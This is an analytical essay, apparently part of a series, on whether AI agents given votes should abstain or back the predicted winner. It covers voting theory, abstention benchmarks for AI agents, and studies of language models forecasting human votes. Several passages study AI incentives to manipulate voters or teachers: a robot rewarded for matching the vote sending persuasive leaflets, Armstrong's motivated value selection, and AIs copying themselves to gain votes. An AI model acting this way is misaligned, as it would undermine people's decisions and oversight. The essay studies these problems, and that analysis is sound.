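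A ballot then has a small effect even when the vote isn't close, and Herrera and colleagues find another reason to abstain, which they call the marginal voter's curse. Suppose the better option has three of five votes, or 60%. One more vote for it would raise its share by seven points, to 67%, while one more vote against it would lower its share by ten, to 50%. A mistaken vote does more harm than a correct vote does good because the better option is usually ahead, and the more votes an option already has, the less another one adds to its share.

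The resulting test is simple. In an electorate of *n* voters with a share *a* of correct ballots, an extra correct vote raises the share by about (1 − *a*)/*n* and an extra mistaken one lowers it by about *a*/*n*. The expected effect of the agent's vote is

[*q*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)*a*]/*n* = (*q* − *a*)/*n*,

so the agent should vote only if it is more accurate than the average ballot.

This result makes the original theory look fragile. Herrera and colleagues let the outcome depend partly on who wins and partly on the margin. In a large election, if the margin has any weight, people behave as if it were all that mattered. This is because a single vote's chance of deciding the winner shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows, while its effect on the margin shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of voters. Poorly informed voters should still abstain, but McMurray's moderate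 thresholds no longer hold. If there are no partisans, everyone less informed than the average voter abstains, which raises the average among those still voting, so more people abstain, until only the best informed are left.

The case for abstaining depends on the formula that turns votes into policy. If the outcome depends on the winner's lead as a share of everyone entitled to vote, rather than of those who did, each ballot moves the outcome by the same amount, however many others vote the same way. Anyone more likely to be right than wrong should then vote. Herrera and colleagues know of no electoral law that works this way, though they think a high turnout may strengthen a winner's mandate in practice.

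The table gives the competence a single agent needs if 70% of the other ballots are right and the agent's errors are independent of theirs.

| What the agent is joining | It should vote if its competence is above |
|---|---|
| An odd number of humans, winner takes all | 70% |
| An even number of humans, winner takes all | 50% |
| A large electorate of unknown size, winner takes all | 60% |
| A large electorate, outcome follows the share of votes cast | 70% |
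| Any electorate, outcome follows the lead as a share of the whole roll | 50% |

### Can an AI tell when to abstain?

All these tests require the agent to know its own competence. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models how an agent could estimate it. Each agent works through a series of practice decisions, learns after each one whether it was right, and updates a probability distribution over its own competence. It votes in the final decision only if it is confident enough that its competence exceeds a chosen standard. Karge proves that the jury theorem's guarantee for large groups extends to an electorate filtered this way, and checks the results with simulations.

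In one of Karge's examples, an agent starts with no opinion about its own competence and has a record equivalent to three right answers and two wrong ones. The probability that it is better than a coin flip is about 66%, so it votes if it requires 50% confidence and abstains if it requires 75%. But a robot joining people who are right 70% of the time should meet a higher standard than a coin flip. With the same record, the probability that it is right more than 70% of the time is only 26%. Its expected competence is 4/7, or about 57%, which is below every threshold in the table except the two at 50%.

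Feedback is the harder problem. A robot soon learns whether it was right about the oat milk, but nobody tells it a year later whether closing the school was the right decision, and the residents may still disagree. The robot could therefore be very well calibrated about coffee without having any record on decisions about schools.

An agent without feedback can check whether it gives the same answer each time it is run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran language-model agents repeatedly on the same questions. Taking the majority answer improved accuracy by no more than two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. Majority voting helped little because an early wrong step often led every run to the same wrong answer. This suggests that the robot has good reason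 to abstain when its runs disagree, but that agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

Comparing answers from different models works better, but it has limits. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was right on 73.4% of a set of olympiad problems when it answered all of them. When it answered only if all four agreed, it was right on 92.5% of the problems it answered, but it answered just over half of the set. On two broader sets of exam questions, accuracy was only 77% and 70% even when the panel was unanimous, because the models made some of the same mistakes. If AIs agreed unanimously about the school, their agreement would call for at least as much caution.

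Current AI agents often act when they should abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested them on pairs of tasks, where one task called for acting and the other for abstaining. On average, they handled 80.6% of the acting tasks correctly and 59.1% of the abstaining tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting, with 79.0% and 76.5%. The agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they were only looking up information. The tasks were not elections, but an AI with the same habit would vote when it should abstain.

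Other models abstain too readily, and for poor reasons. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that merely adding "Unknown" to the list of answers made models abstain more and lowered their accuracy. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that always had an answer. One small model chose it on 7.1% of a set of science questions. A version of the same model trained on preferences between answers chose it on 86.5%, and its accuracy was 49 points lower than on the same questions without the option. These small models are far weaker than the ones a town would consult, but they show why a blank ballot is poor evidence of humility. The robot may have left it blank because of its training or the ballot's layout.

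Copying human abstainers wouldn't teach an AI when uncertainty is a good reason to abstain, since people also abstain for other reasons. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had language models play individual members and predict their votes. All the models were bad at predicting abstentions. Most of the real abstentions came from groups that are usually in opposition, which are freer to abstain than a governing coalition that needs its votes. An AI that learned from these members when to abstain would mainly learn parliamentary tactics.

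It is also unclear whether language models can reason about pivotal votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a way to test part of this skill. It gives a model its preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, then checks by exhaustive search whether the model found the ballot that served it best. The swing voter has a harder task because she can't see the other ballots and has to infer what they would mean if hers decided the result.

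### When abstaining changes the result

Even an agent that rightly judges itself incompetent can do damage by abstaining, because some rules count a missing vote as a vote against. Suppose the town may close the school only if a majority of all eligible voters agree. With 100 residents on the roll, closure needs 51 votes, so it passes if 60 residents want it. If 50 robots are added to the roll and all abstain out of deference, closure needs 76 votes and fails with the same 60. Even 20 abstaining robots would block it, because closure would then need 61 votes.

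Under this rule, abstaining can be a robot's worst option. Suppose three residents are each right with probability 0.7, the robot is right with probability 0.6, and closing the school requires three of the four votes. Suppose also that closing and keeping the school are equally likely to be right. If the robot abstains, the school closes only if all three residents agree, and the town decides correctly 65.8% of the time. If the robot votes on its own weak judgement, the figure is 75.25%. If it always votes for closure, it defers to the residents, because any two of them can then close the school, and accuracy returns to the 78.4% they would reach by themselves.

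Quorums cause similar trouble. Suppose a vote counts only if at least half of the roll takes part. If 55 of 100 residents vote, the result is valid, but adding 50 robots that don't vote lowers turnout to 55 out of 150 and voids the result. If blank ballots count towards the quorum, robots that cast them can make a vote valid when too few residents took part. Thirty residents alone would fall short of the 50 they need, but 50 blank ballots from the robots would raise turnout to 80 out of 150, and 16 residents could then close the school.

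Dearnaley predicts that an aligned AI would decline a vote if offered one. Under these rules, declining a vote is quite different from holding one and abstaining. A robot that is not on the electoral roll doesn't change the rules for residents. If the law puts it on the roll anyway, abstaining is neutral only where the rules don't count people who don't vote.

Fifty robots that had to stay on the roll could still cancel out their own effect under the absolute-majority rule if 25 voted for closure and 25 against. Closure would then need 51 residents to reach the required 76 votes, the same number of residents as before the robots arrived. The robots would have to agree on the split beforehand and explain it to the town, since residents who saw 25 robots vote to close their school might not realise the robots were deferring to them.

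## Voting for the predicted winner

Robots can cancel out each other's votes only if there is an even number of them and they can coordinate. A single robot that faces a fine for abstaining has to pick a side, and Dearnaley expects it to vote for the option most likely to win the human vote, so as to leave the residents' decision unchanged.

Suppose an odd number of residents choose between two options by simple majority. If the forecast is right, the robot's vote changes nothing. If the forecast is wrong, the robot votes for the losing side, which matters only when the residents' margin is one vote. The result is then a tie, decided by a coin toss. With an even number of residents, the robot's vote matters only if they are exactly tied, so it can't overturn a majority.

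If the law allows abstaining and the rules don't count missing votes, abstaining never disturbs the human result, so forecasting can only equal it.

### When the likely winner is the wrong choice

Even a robot that has to vote should sometimes back the option it expects to lose. Suppose 101 residents are voting on whether to keep the school, and somebody has been handing out the leaflet that gives the wrong number of pupils. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that few people read it, in which case each resident independently votes to keep the school with probability 0.7. It thinks there is a 20% chance that most people read it, in which case that probability is 0.45.

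Call this probability *p*, and let *C* be the number of ways to choose 50 residents out of 101, about 2 × 10^29. The chance that keeping the school wins by 51 to 50 is

*C* × *p*^51 × (1 − *p*)^50,

and the chance that closing it wins by 51 to 50 is

*C* × *p*^50 × (1 − *p*)^51.

The last column of the table weights the two cases by 80% and 20%.

| Human result | Few read the leaflet | Most read it | Overall |
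|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping wins | over 99.99% | 15.6% | 83.1% |
| Keeping wins by one vote | 0.002% | 4.29% | 0.86% |
| Closing wins by one vote | 0.001% | 5.24% | 1.05% |

Keeping the school is the clear favourite, but closing it is more likely than keeping it to win by exactly one vote. A robot's vote to keep the school would turn the human result into a coin toss 1.05% of the time, compared with 0.86% for a vote to close it. The robot therefore interferes less by voting to close the school.

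As with abstaining, the robot should consider only the cases where its ballot matters. If few people read the leaflet, the vote to keep the school wins by about 40, and the robot's ballot doesn't affect the result. If one vote separates the two sides, the odds are about 924 to 1 that most residents read the leaflet, and in that case closing the school is ahead 55% of the time. The problem arises because the robot doesn't know *p*. If it did, the likelier winner would also be more likely to lead by one vote.

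Even very strong forecasts can mislead in this way. A robot that is 99% sure that few people read the leaflet gives keeping the school a 99.2% chance of winning, but it should still vote to close the school. Voting to keep it becomes the safer choice only when the robot is about 99.9% sure.

In the original example, though, one robot making the better choice saves the human result only about once in a thousand elections. A vote to close the school because the robot expected the town to keep it open would also be hard to explain, so the robot's makers might reasonably prefer Dearnaley's simpler rule.

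### Many robots with one forecast

A shared forecast is more dangerous because the AIs all make the same mistake. If *k* AIs vote for the wrong side, they overturn any human lead smaller than *k*. For example, twenty AIs can turn a human vote of 60 to 41 for keeping the school into a total of 61 to 60 for closing it.

In the leaflet example, 20 robots that all vote for the likely winner overturn the human result 13.7% of the time. The residents vote for closure only 16.9% of the time, so the robots undo about four in five of those decisions. If all 20 voted for closure instead, they would overturn the human result 4.3% of the time. With 32 or more robots, voting for closure overturns the result more often than voting for the likely winner, because that many votes can overcome the large lead that keeping the school has when few people read the leaflet.

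The robots would do better to split ten and ten, which leaves the result unchanged and requires no forecast. If they can't coordinate, each could toss a coin, since 20 tosses usually leave one side only a few votes ahead. Voting for the predicted winner puts all 20 votes on the same side, so if the forecast is wrong, they all count against the humans' choice.

Using several forecasts helps only if they go wrong on different occasions. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes point out in *Projecting Confidence* (2021) that polling errors can be correlated across surveys and that the total error is often about twice the sampling error pollsters report. They blame this for the many 2016 forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a better than 90% chance of winning. AIs that relied on different forecasters that year would mostly have voted the same way.

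### Correct forecasts that change the outcome

Under some rules, robots can change the result even when they correctly predict which side most residents support. Suppose closing the school requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and 55 of 100 residents vote for it. If only the residents vote, the closure fails. If 100 robots predict the majority's choice and vote for it too, the closure passes with 155 of 200 votes, or 77.5%. Thirty-five robots would have been enough, because 90 of 135 votes is exactly two-thirds.

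These robots should have predicted whether the closure would pass, not which side would get more votes. Had they predicted that it would fail and voted against it, the result would have stood. But wrongly voting against the closure can easily change the result, because each vote against cancels two in favour. If 70 out of 100 residents support closure, six robots that wrongly vote against it reduce support to 66% and block it. A fleet's votes cancel out under this rule only if it casts two in favour for every one against.

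Correct forecasts also distort the margin. If 100 robots back the winner, a human split of 55 to 45 becomes 155 to 45, which changes how the money is split when the town divides its education budget in proportion to the votes. To keep the shares the same, 55 robots would have to vote with the majority and 45 with the minority, so they would need to predict the shares and not just the winner.

With more than two options, ranking the human winner first can make it lose. Suppose four residents are ranking five sites for a playground:

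| Residents | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Two | Quay, Park, Hill, Mill, Field |
| One | Hill, Mill, Field, Quay, Park |
| One | Park, Hill, Mill, Field, Quay |

The town uses Copeland's rule, which compares every pair of sites, adding a point for each win and subtracting one for each loss. Park loses to Quay but beats the other three, for a score of 2. Quay beats Park and ties with the rest, for a score of 1. No other site scores more than 1, so Park wins.

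A robot correctly predicts this and submits the ranking Park, Quay, Hill, Mill, Field. Quay still beats Park, now by 3 to 2. The robot also ranks Quay above Hill, Mill and Field, which breaks Quay's ties with those three sites in Quay's favour. Quay therefore beats every other site and wins with 4 points to Park's 2. If the robot had abstained, Park would have won.

A voting rule satisfies positive involvement if adding a ballot that ranks the winner first can never make that option lose. *Split Cycle* (2020) shows that Copeland's rule, Beat Path and Ranked Pairs all fail this test, and introduces a rule that passes. According to *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021), the failure is common among rules that always elect an option that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024)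 proves that no rule based on rankings can satisfy positive involvement, always elect such an option, and have three other properties that theorists often want. The problem doesn't arise when each voter names one option and the most popular wins. Under other rules, the robot has to predict how its whole ranking will interact with everyone else's, which is much harder than predicting the winner.

### Copying AIs to gain votes

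So far, the number of robots has depended only on how many the town happens to own. But anyone with enough hardware can create more, and Dearnaley warns against letting an AI win a disagreement by running many copies of itself that each have a vote. The AI could also modify the copies slightly, or create quite different AIs that share its opinion. Copying is useful when disagreements are settled by vote, though he thinks it is unlikely to persuade anyone when AIs settle them by presenting evidence.

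The worry is older than his essay. *Ideas wanted*, a discussion post on LessWrong, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if software could run human minds and copy them at will. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate their creation.

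AIs that honestly vote for the predicted winner have no reason to copy themselves, since they aren't trying to get their own way. But they give people a reason to manipulate the forecast. If a thousand robots follow the same forecast, anyone who can manipulate it controls a thousand votes. Residents would also have a reason to lie to pollsters, because an answer that changes the predicted winner changes every robot's vote, while a resident's own ballot counts only once.

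A voting rule could in theory make copying useless, but it would have serious drawbacks. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies rules under which nobody gains by casting the same ballot more than once and nobody is worse off for voting. Under these two conditions, a duplicate ballot never changes the result. The first condition means that the original voter does at least as well without the duplicate. The second means that another voter with the same preferences does at least as well by casting it, so the outcome must be the same either way.

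Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule can treat all options alike and still always pick a definite winner. With two options, if duplicates make no difference, a vote of 100 to 1 must have the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, and a rule that treats both options alike can't break that tie. Random rules avoid this problem but don't help much. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer worked out which random rules resist copying, under a stricter condition that also covers extra ballots that differ from the first. With two options, even the most responsive of these follows the voters only when they all agree and tosses a coin otherwise, so one dissenter in a town of 10,000 would be enough to leave the decision about the school to chance.

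The town could instead favour keeping the school open and close it only if the vote is unanimous. Copying would then achieve nothing, but any one resident or robot could keep the school open.

Controlling who gets a ballot is therefore more practical. In *3. Uploading*, a later part of his sequence, Dearnaley proposes that all software copies of a person share that person's one original vote. This works because the copies all come from one person with a single body to count, whereas an AI has no such original. If each model had a vote, a manufacturer could get a hundred votes by releasing a hundred slightly different models. If each manufacturer had a vote, companies would have a say in whether the town keeps its school. Dearnaley avoids the problem by giving AIs no votes.

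### Replacing a vote with a forecast

In all these cases the residents still vote, so a robot's forecast can at worst tip the count. If a town let the forecast decide without holding a vote, every wrong forecast would overrule the residents, however large their majority. In the leaflet example, a single robot that votes for the likely winner overturns the human result about 0.5% of the time, after allowing for the coin toss. If the town skips the vote and adopts the likely winner, it gets the opposite of what its residents would have chosen 16.9% of the time.

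Votes are slow and expensive, so a town can't hold one on every small decision. If a forecast of the result were accurate enough, holding the vote might seem pointless. A reader called Charlie argues this in a comment on *Human-AI Complementarity*, a blog post by Sophie Bridgers and colleagues about combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems. He says a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's answer and treat it as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He adds that the AI has more opportunity to manipulate a committee that meets in the real world than one that exists only in its own reasoning.

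Charlie was answering Bridgers, who had argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values. In her view, an AI's action accords with those values only if people actually find it desirable, at least when they judge under the best conditions. She accepts that people often misjudge their own values, and would address this by giving them time, incentives to reflect and help from AI.

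Charlie agrees about the source but doubts that people can become accurate in this way. Their conclusions change with what they have read and how someone frames the question, and some people may think snap judgements are an important part of being human. He would rather the AI learn a version of human values that is robust to such inconsistency.

His point also weakens the case for replacement. If the committee's answer depends on how someone presents the proposal, the AI could predict many different answers, and it chooses which presentation to simulate. The problem gets worse if the AI searches for a proposal that the simulated committee will accept. If the forecast wrongly predicts approval for one bad proposal in a hundred, an AI that tries 500 bad proposals will find about five that seem to have human approval, and the simulated committee cannot detect the repeated attempts.

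Some evidence suggests that human judgement still adds something when AI judgement is good. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the paper behind the post, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and AI raters check the facts in AI outputs. Combining the human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. However, the task was about facts, and nobody can look up whether closing the school was right.

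Replacing votes with forecasts also removes the evidence of whether the forecasts are right. A town could keep some of that evidence by holding a real vote on a random sample of questions and comparing the results with the forecasts. It would need about 60 correct forecasts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, because a forecaster that is wrong 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. At two such votes a year, reaching 60 would take 30 years, and both the town's residents and its software would have changed by then.

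The strongest reason to hold the vote may be that it changes what people think. Residents who know they must decide about the school may read the budget, visit a classroom or argue with a neighbour. A forecast of how they would vote today misses what they would have learned, and a forecast that allows for this has to predict a debate that won't take place. Replacing the vote with a forecast is easier to defend for small, frequent choices that people have voted on many times before, and where a mistake is easy to reverse.

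### Forecasts that move voters

A forecast can also change the vote it predicts. In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues showed some people a candidate's expected share of the vote and others the candidate's chance of winning. The two numbers carry much the same information, but an expected 55% of the vote can mean a very high chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten of them mistook it for a share of the vote.

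In a second experiment, a game that simulated elections, people voted less often as the stated odds moved away from 50:50. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of real elections in French overseas territories, where people used to vote after exit polls had been released. The study found that this timing lowered turnout by 12 percentage points.

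Publishing a forecast can make it wrong if it mainly discourages the side that is ahead from voting. Suppose 520 residents want to keep the school and 480 want to close it, and 70% of each group plans to vote. Without a published forecast, the school would survive by 364 votes to 336. If the robot announces that the school is almost certainly safe, and turnout among its supporters drops to 64%, they cast only 333 votes and the school closes.

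Errors can spread in the same way. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its live forecast handled partial counts incorrectly. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on a betting market then moved above 50% and US government bond yields rose slightly. A robot that checked both the forecast and the market would have had two sources that reflected the same error.

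The simplest precaution is for robots to keep their forecasts and ballots secret until the polls close. That wouldn't be enough if everyone knew that the robots always backed the favourite, because supporters of the trailing side would expect the robots to vote against them too and might see little point in voting.

### Rewards for matching the vote

Secrecy doesn't help if the robot has its own reason to make the forecast come true. Suppose its makers give it one point whenever its ballot matches the human result. It then gains from anything that makes the town easier to predict. If it is 70% sure that the town will keep the school, it expects 0.7 points. If it could raise that to 95% by sending residents a persuasive leaflet, its expected score would rise by 0.25 points, even if it thought the school should close.

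The best forecaster may also be the best placed to do this. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a company whose AI talks to everyone through a personal device. It learns how people influence one another, so it can predict which ideas will spread and work out how to promote public policies that benefit the company. The company tells the AI to maximise profits, but a reward for correctly predicting votes would also give it a reason to use these methods.

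An agent can have an incentive to influence its teachers even without a reward for matching. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that isn't sure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask which is right, and it knows the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, which is worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it will still count each death as half a point, so it will cause three deaths for 1.5 points. It therefore chooses not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would choose to ask.

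Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, in which an agent uses its present values to influence the values it will learn. His examples include choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, asking leading questions, and offering bribes. A robot that adopts the town's decision as its goal has the same incentive. If keeping the school open would be easier for the robot than closing it, the robot gains when the town votes to keep it open.

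Manipulation is a more serious problem if the robot defers to the votes themselves than if it defers to the values behind them. A robot that defers to the values and reasons correctly will discount a vote it has manipulated, because that vote is poor evidence of those values. If the robot defers to the votes, the manipulated result is right by definition, and nothing in its goal counts against the manipulation. This is a serious weakness of the ballot reading, and the predicted-winner rule has the same weakness if the robot's goal is simply to match the result.

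Armstrong proposes a condition that would remove the temptation, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. An action may change what the agent believes about values, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that residents' values favour keeping the school. It plans a fair poll that has a 60% chance of raising this to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 40%. On average, it will still be 70% sure:

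0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

A poll with leading questions that the robot expects to leave it 95% sure would break the condition.

Armstrong requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn, not just on average. Suppose his agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. It expects 1.5 points. If it learns that the right option is whichever is harder to make, it will make only one and expects 1 point. It would therefore rather not learn this, even though learning it leaves its belief in cake at 50%. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this requirement.

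He offers a rougher alternative that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When its goal changes from *u* to *v*, its score becomes

*v* − (the *v* it expects after the change) + (the *u* it would have expected without the change).

The second term removes any advantage from acquiring an easy goal, and the third compensates the agent for giving up its old one, so the robot would gain nothing from steering the town towards the easier decision. But the agent would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It might not protect the mechanism that updates its goals, or it might build other agents that lack it.

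Another of Armstrong's ideas is easier to apply to the narrower job of forecasting. He suggests rewarding an AI that only answers questions as if nobody had read its answer. The town could approximate this by sealing a random sample of the robot's forecasts until after the vote and scoring only those. The robot would then gain nothing from a published forecast's effect on the vote. It could still gain by sending leaflets, so the town would also have to keep it out of the campaign.

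## How well AI systems predict human votes

An AI that votes for the predicted winner relies on its forecast, which can be wrong even if the AI has no reason to cheat. Researchers have tested such forecasts by checking whether a model predicts how a particular person votes, and whether its predictions for many people add up to the right total. A model can pass either test and fail the other, so a figure such as "85% accurate" doesn't show whether the AI can predict the winner.

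### Predicting one person's ballot

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, short profiles of 10,912 Americans who had answered a national election survey in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and the models predicted whether the person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican. These were real people, unlike the imaginary voters of Fulay and colleagues, and the predictions matched about 85% of their reported votes.

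A coin toss, which would match 50% of the votes, is a weak baseline when the profile includes ideology, since most American liberals vote Democratic and most conservatives vote Republican. Qi and colleagues also left out everyone who stayed at home or chose a third party. Both models had learned from text written after these elections, an advantage nobody has before polling day.

Choices between policies are harder to predict than choices between parties. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), takes up Hidalgo's 2018 proposal to give each citizen a digital twin, a software model of that person that would help them take part in far more decisions than they have time for. The thesis uses an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula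 and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time.

The baseline, a "bundle rule", assumes that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing people always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction. This part of the thesis first appeared as a paper in 2024, so its models, the best of which was LLaMA-2 7B, are several generations old.

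### What a digital twin adds

A twin can draw on much more than a few demographic facts. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. They measured accuracy by closeness, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83.3%. The best twins scored 78.8%. More personal data improved accuracy with diminishing returns, and a person's raw past answers worked better than a written summary of them.

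People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how accurately any twin can predict their answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a twin from each transcript. Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. On a general social survey, the twins scored 83% on this measure, or 86% with survey answers added, compared with 74% for models given only demographics. Toubia and colleagues built twins from answers to more than 500 questions. Those twins were 72% accurate, or 88% relative to people's own consistency, which implies that people's consistency was about 82%.

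These results look less impressive when compared with those of a model given no information about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with the people Toubia's twins were based on. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
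|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A language model with no personal data | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The same model with over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers score 62.9% because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. Almost all of the improvement over that score comes from the language model's general idea of how people answer, and the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. The twins' predictions are no closer to the truth, but they correctly show which person gave the higher answer.

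Newer models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall.

The results of these studies probably differ partly because the questions did. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best twins reached a correlation of 0.59, but on questions from the same survey that supplied the twins' data. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, and they suspect that earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments that were in the models' training data. A vote on one town's school is more like a new topic. Peng and colleagues' twins also did worse on political questions than on most others.

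### How individual errors add up

Suppose 1,000 residents vote, 550 to keep the school and 450 to close it, and a model predicts 85% of the ballots correctly, so it gets 150 wrong. If 75 of the errors are on each side, they cancel and the predicted total is exactly right. If all 150 are for residents who voted to keep the school, the model predicts 400 votes for keeping it and predicts the wrong winner. At 85% accuracy, the predicted share can therefore be off by 0 to 15 points.

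Independent errors mostly cancel. If the model has a 15% chance of misreading each resident, it will misread about 82 of those who want to keep the school and about 68 of those who want to close it, because more residents want to keep it. It then predicts about 536 votes for keeping the school, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 11 or so. The predicted lead is about 70 votes instead of 100, but the model still predicts the right winner about 99.9% of the time. This agrees with work by Majumdar and colleagues, described by Qi and colleagues, in which AI choices matched human ones more consistently for whole groups than for individuals.

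Errors that lean one way do not average out, however many people the model covers. Qi and colleagues found that the predicted vote share of some demographic groups was wrong by 10 points or more, even though individual accuracy stayed near 85%. If accuracy within such a group was also 85%, a 10-point error means that the model misread 12.5% of the group in one direction and 2.5% in the other.

Asking the model again doesn't help, because repetition removes only the randomness in its predictions, not the underlying mistake. Suppose a young teacher is going to vote to keep the school, but the model predicts in 60% of its runs that she will vote to close it. If the AI takes the majority of 101 runs, it will predict her vote incorrectly about 98% of the time.

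Counting one best guess per person can bias the predicted total even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose 100 residents look identical to the model, and it correctly gives each a 60% chance of voting to keep the school. Its best guess for each resident is a vote to keep it, so it predicts 100 to 0. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 to 40, which is right. The method that predicts the most individual ballots correctly can therefore be a bad way to predict the total. Qi and colleagues prove that a weighted average of several totals made from probabilities is never further off than the worst of them, and point out that this guarantee doesn't apply to majority votes.

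AI systems can predict vote totals fairly accurately. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech elections from voters' social and demographic profiles, using "soft voting", which normally means adding up probabilities instead of counting single guesses. The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 points on average, which is comparable to a good poll. Smaller models' predictions drifted towards the national average and made different groups look too similar.

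In the Brazilian data, predictions helped most when the sample was small. Gudiño-Rosero calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the whole group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for another fifth of the participants, from a language model trained on those 13 people, raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

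### How sure the robot can be of the winner

The robot can't judge how confident to be from a total alone. It must also be well calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as it expects to be. There is much less evidence on calibration than on accuracy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues, who found that language models were accurate and well calibrated when they predicted people's votes on new policy statements from the same people's earlier votes. The paper reports no test of its own. Its proposal depends heavily on calibration because an AI representative would estimate the probability that each investor supports a motion, multiply it by that investor's share of the fund, and add up the results.

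If three investors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund and have a 60%, 90% and 20% chance of supporting a motion, expected support is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61.

The proposal also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no, which would make support appear to be 80%. Neither figure is much use if the probabilities are wrong, but investors' own votes are scarce. Only 2% of eligible investors signed up for a pilot in which the fund manager Vanguard let them choose a voting policy.

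A model may misjudge many people in the same way, so even with good probabilities for individuals, it can be badly overconfident about the winner if it treats its errors as independent. Suppose it expects 52% of 1,000 residents to vote to keep the school. If its errors were independent, its total would miss by about 1.3 points on average, and keeping the school would win about 90% of the time. If its totals miss by 2.5 points on average, as in the Czech simulations, the chance falls to about 74% (assuming that the misses follow a bell curve). If they miss by 10 points, as Qi and colleagues found for some groups, it falls to 56%.

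### Whom the models get wrong

The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, strong political views on either side, or very high or very low religious attendance. In the Brazilian study, all six models also predicted college graduates better than everyone else, and liberals better than conservatives and centrists. Three models were slightly better with younger people, and accuracy did not differ consistently between men and women. Qi and colleagues cite von der Heyde and colleagues' study of the 2024 European Parliament elections, in which accuracy varied a lot between countries and languages. In a town whose poorest families depend most on the school, predictions could therefore be least accurate for the people with the most at stake.

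Some of the errors were also systematic. Compared with the people they copied, the twins trusted others more, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, and often avoided reasoning mistakes that people make. Such a twin would probably fail to predict the vote of someone who had believed the leaflet with the wrong number of pupils.

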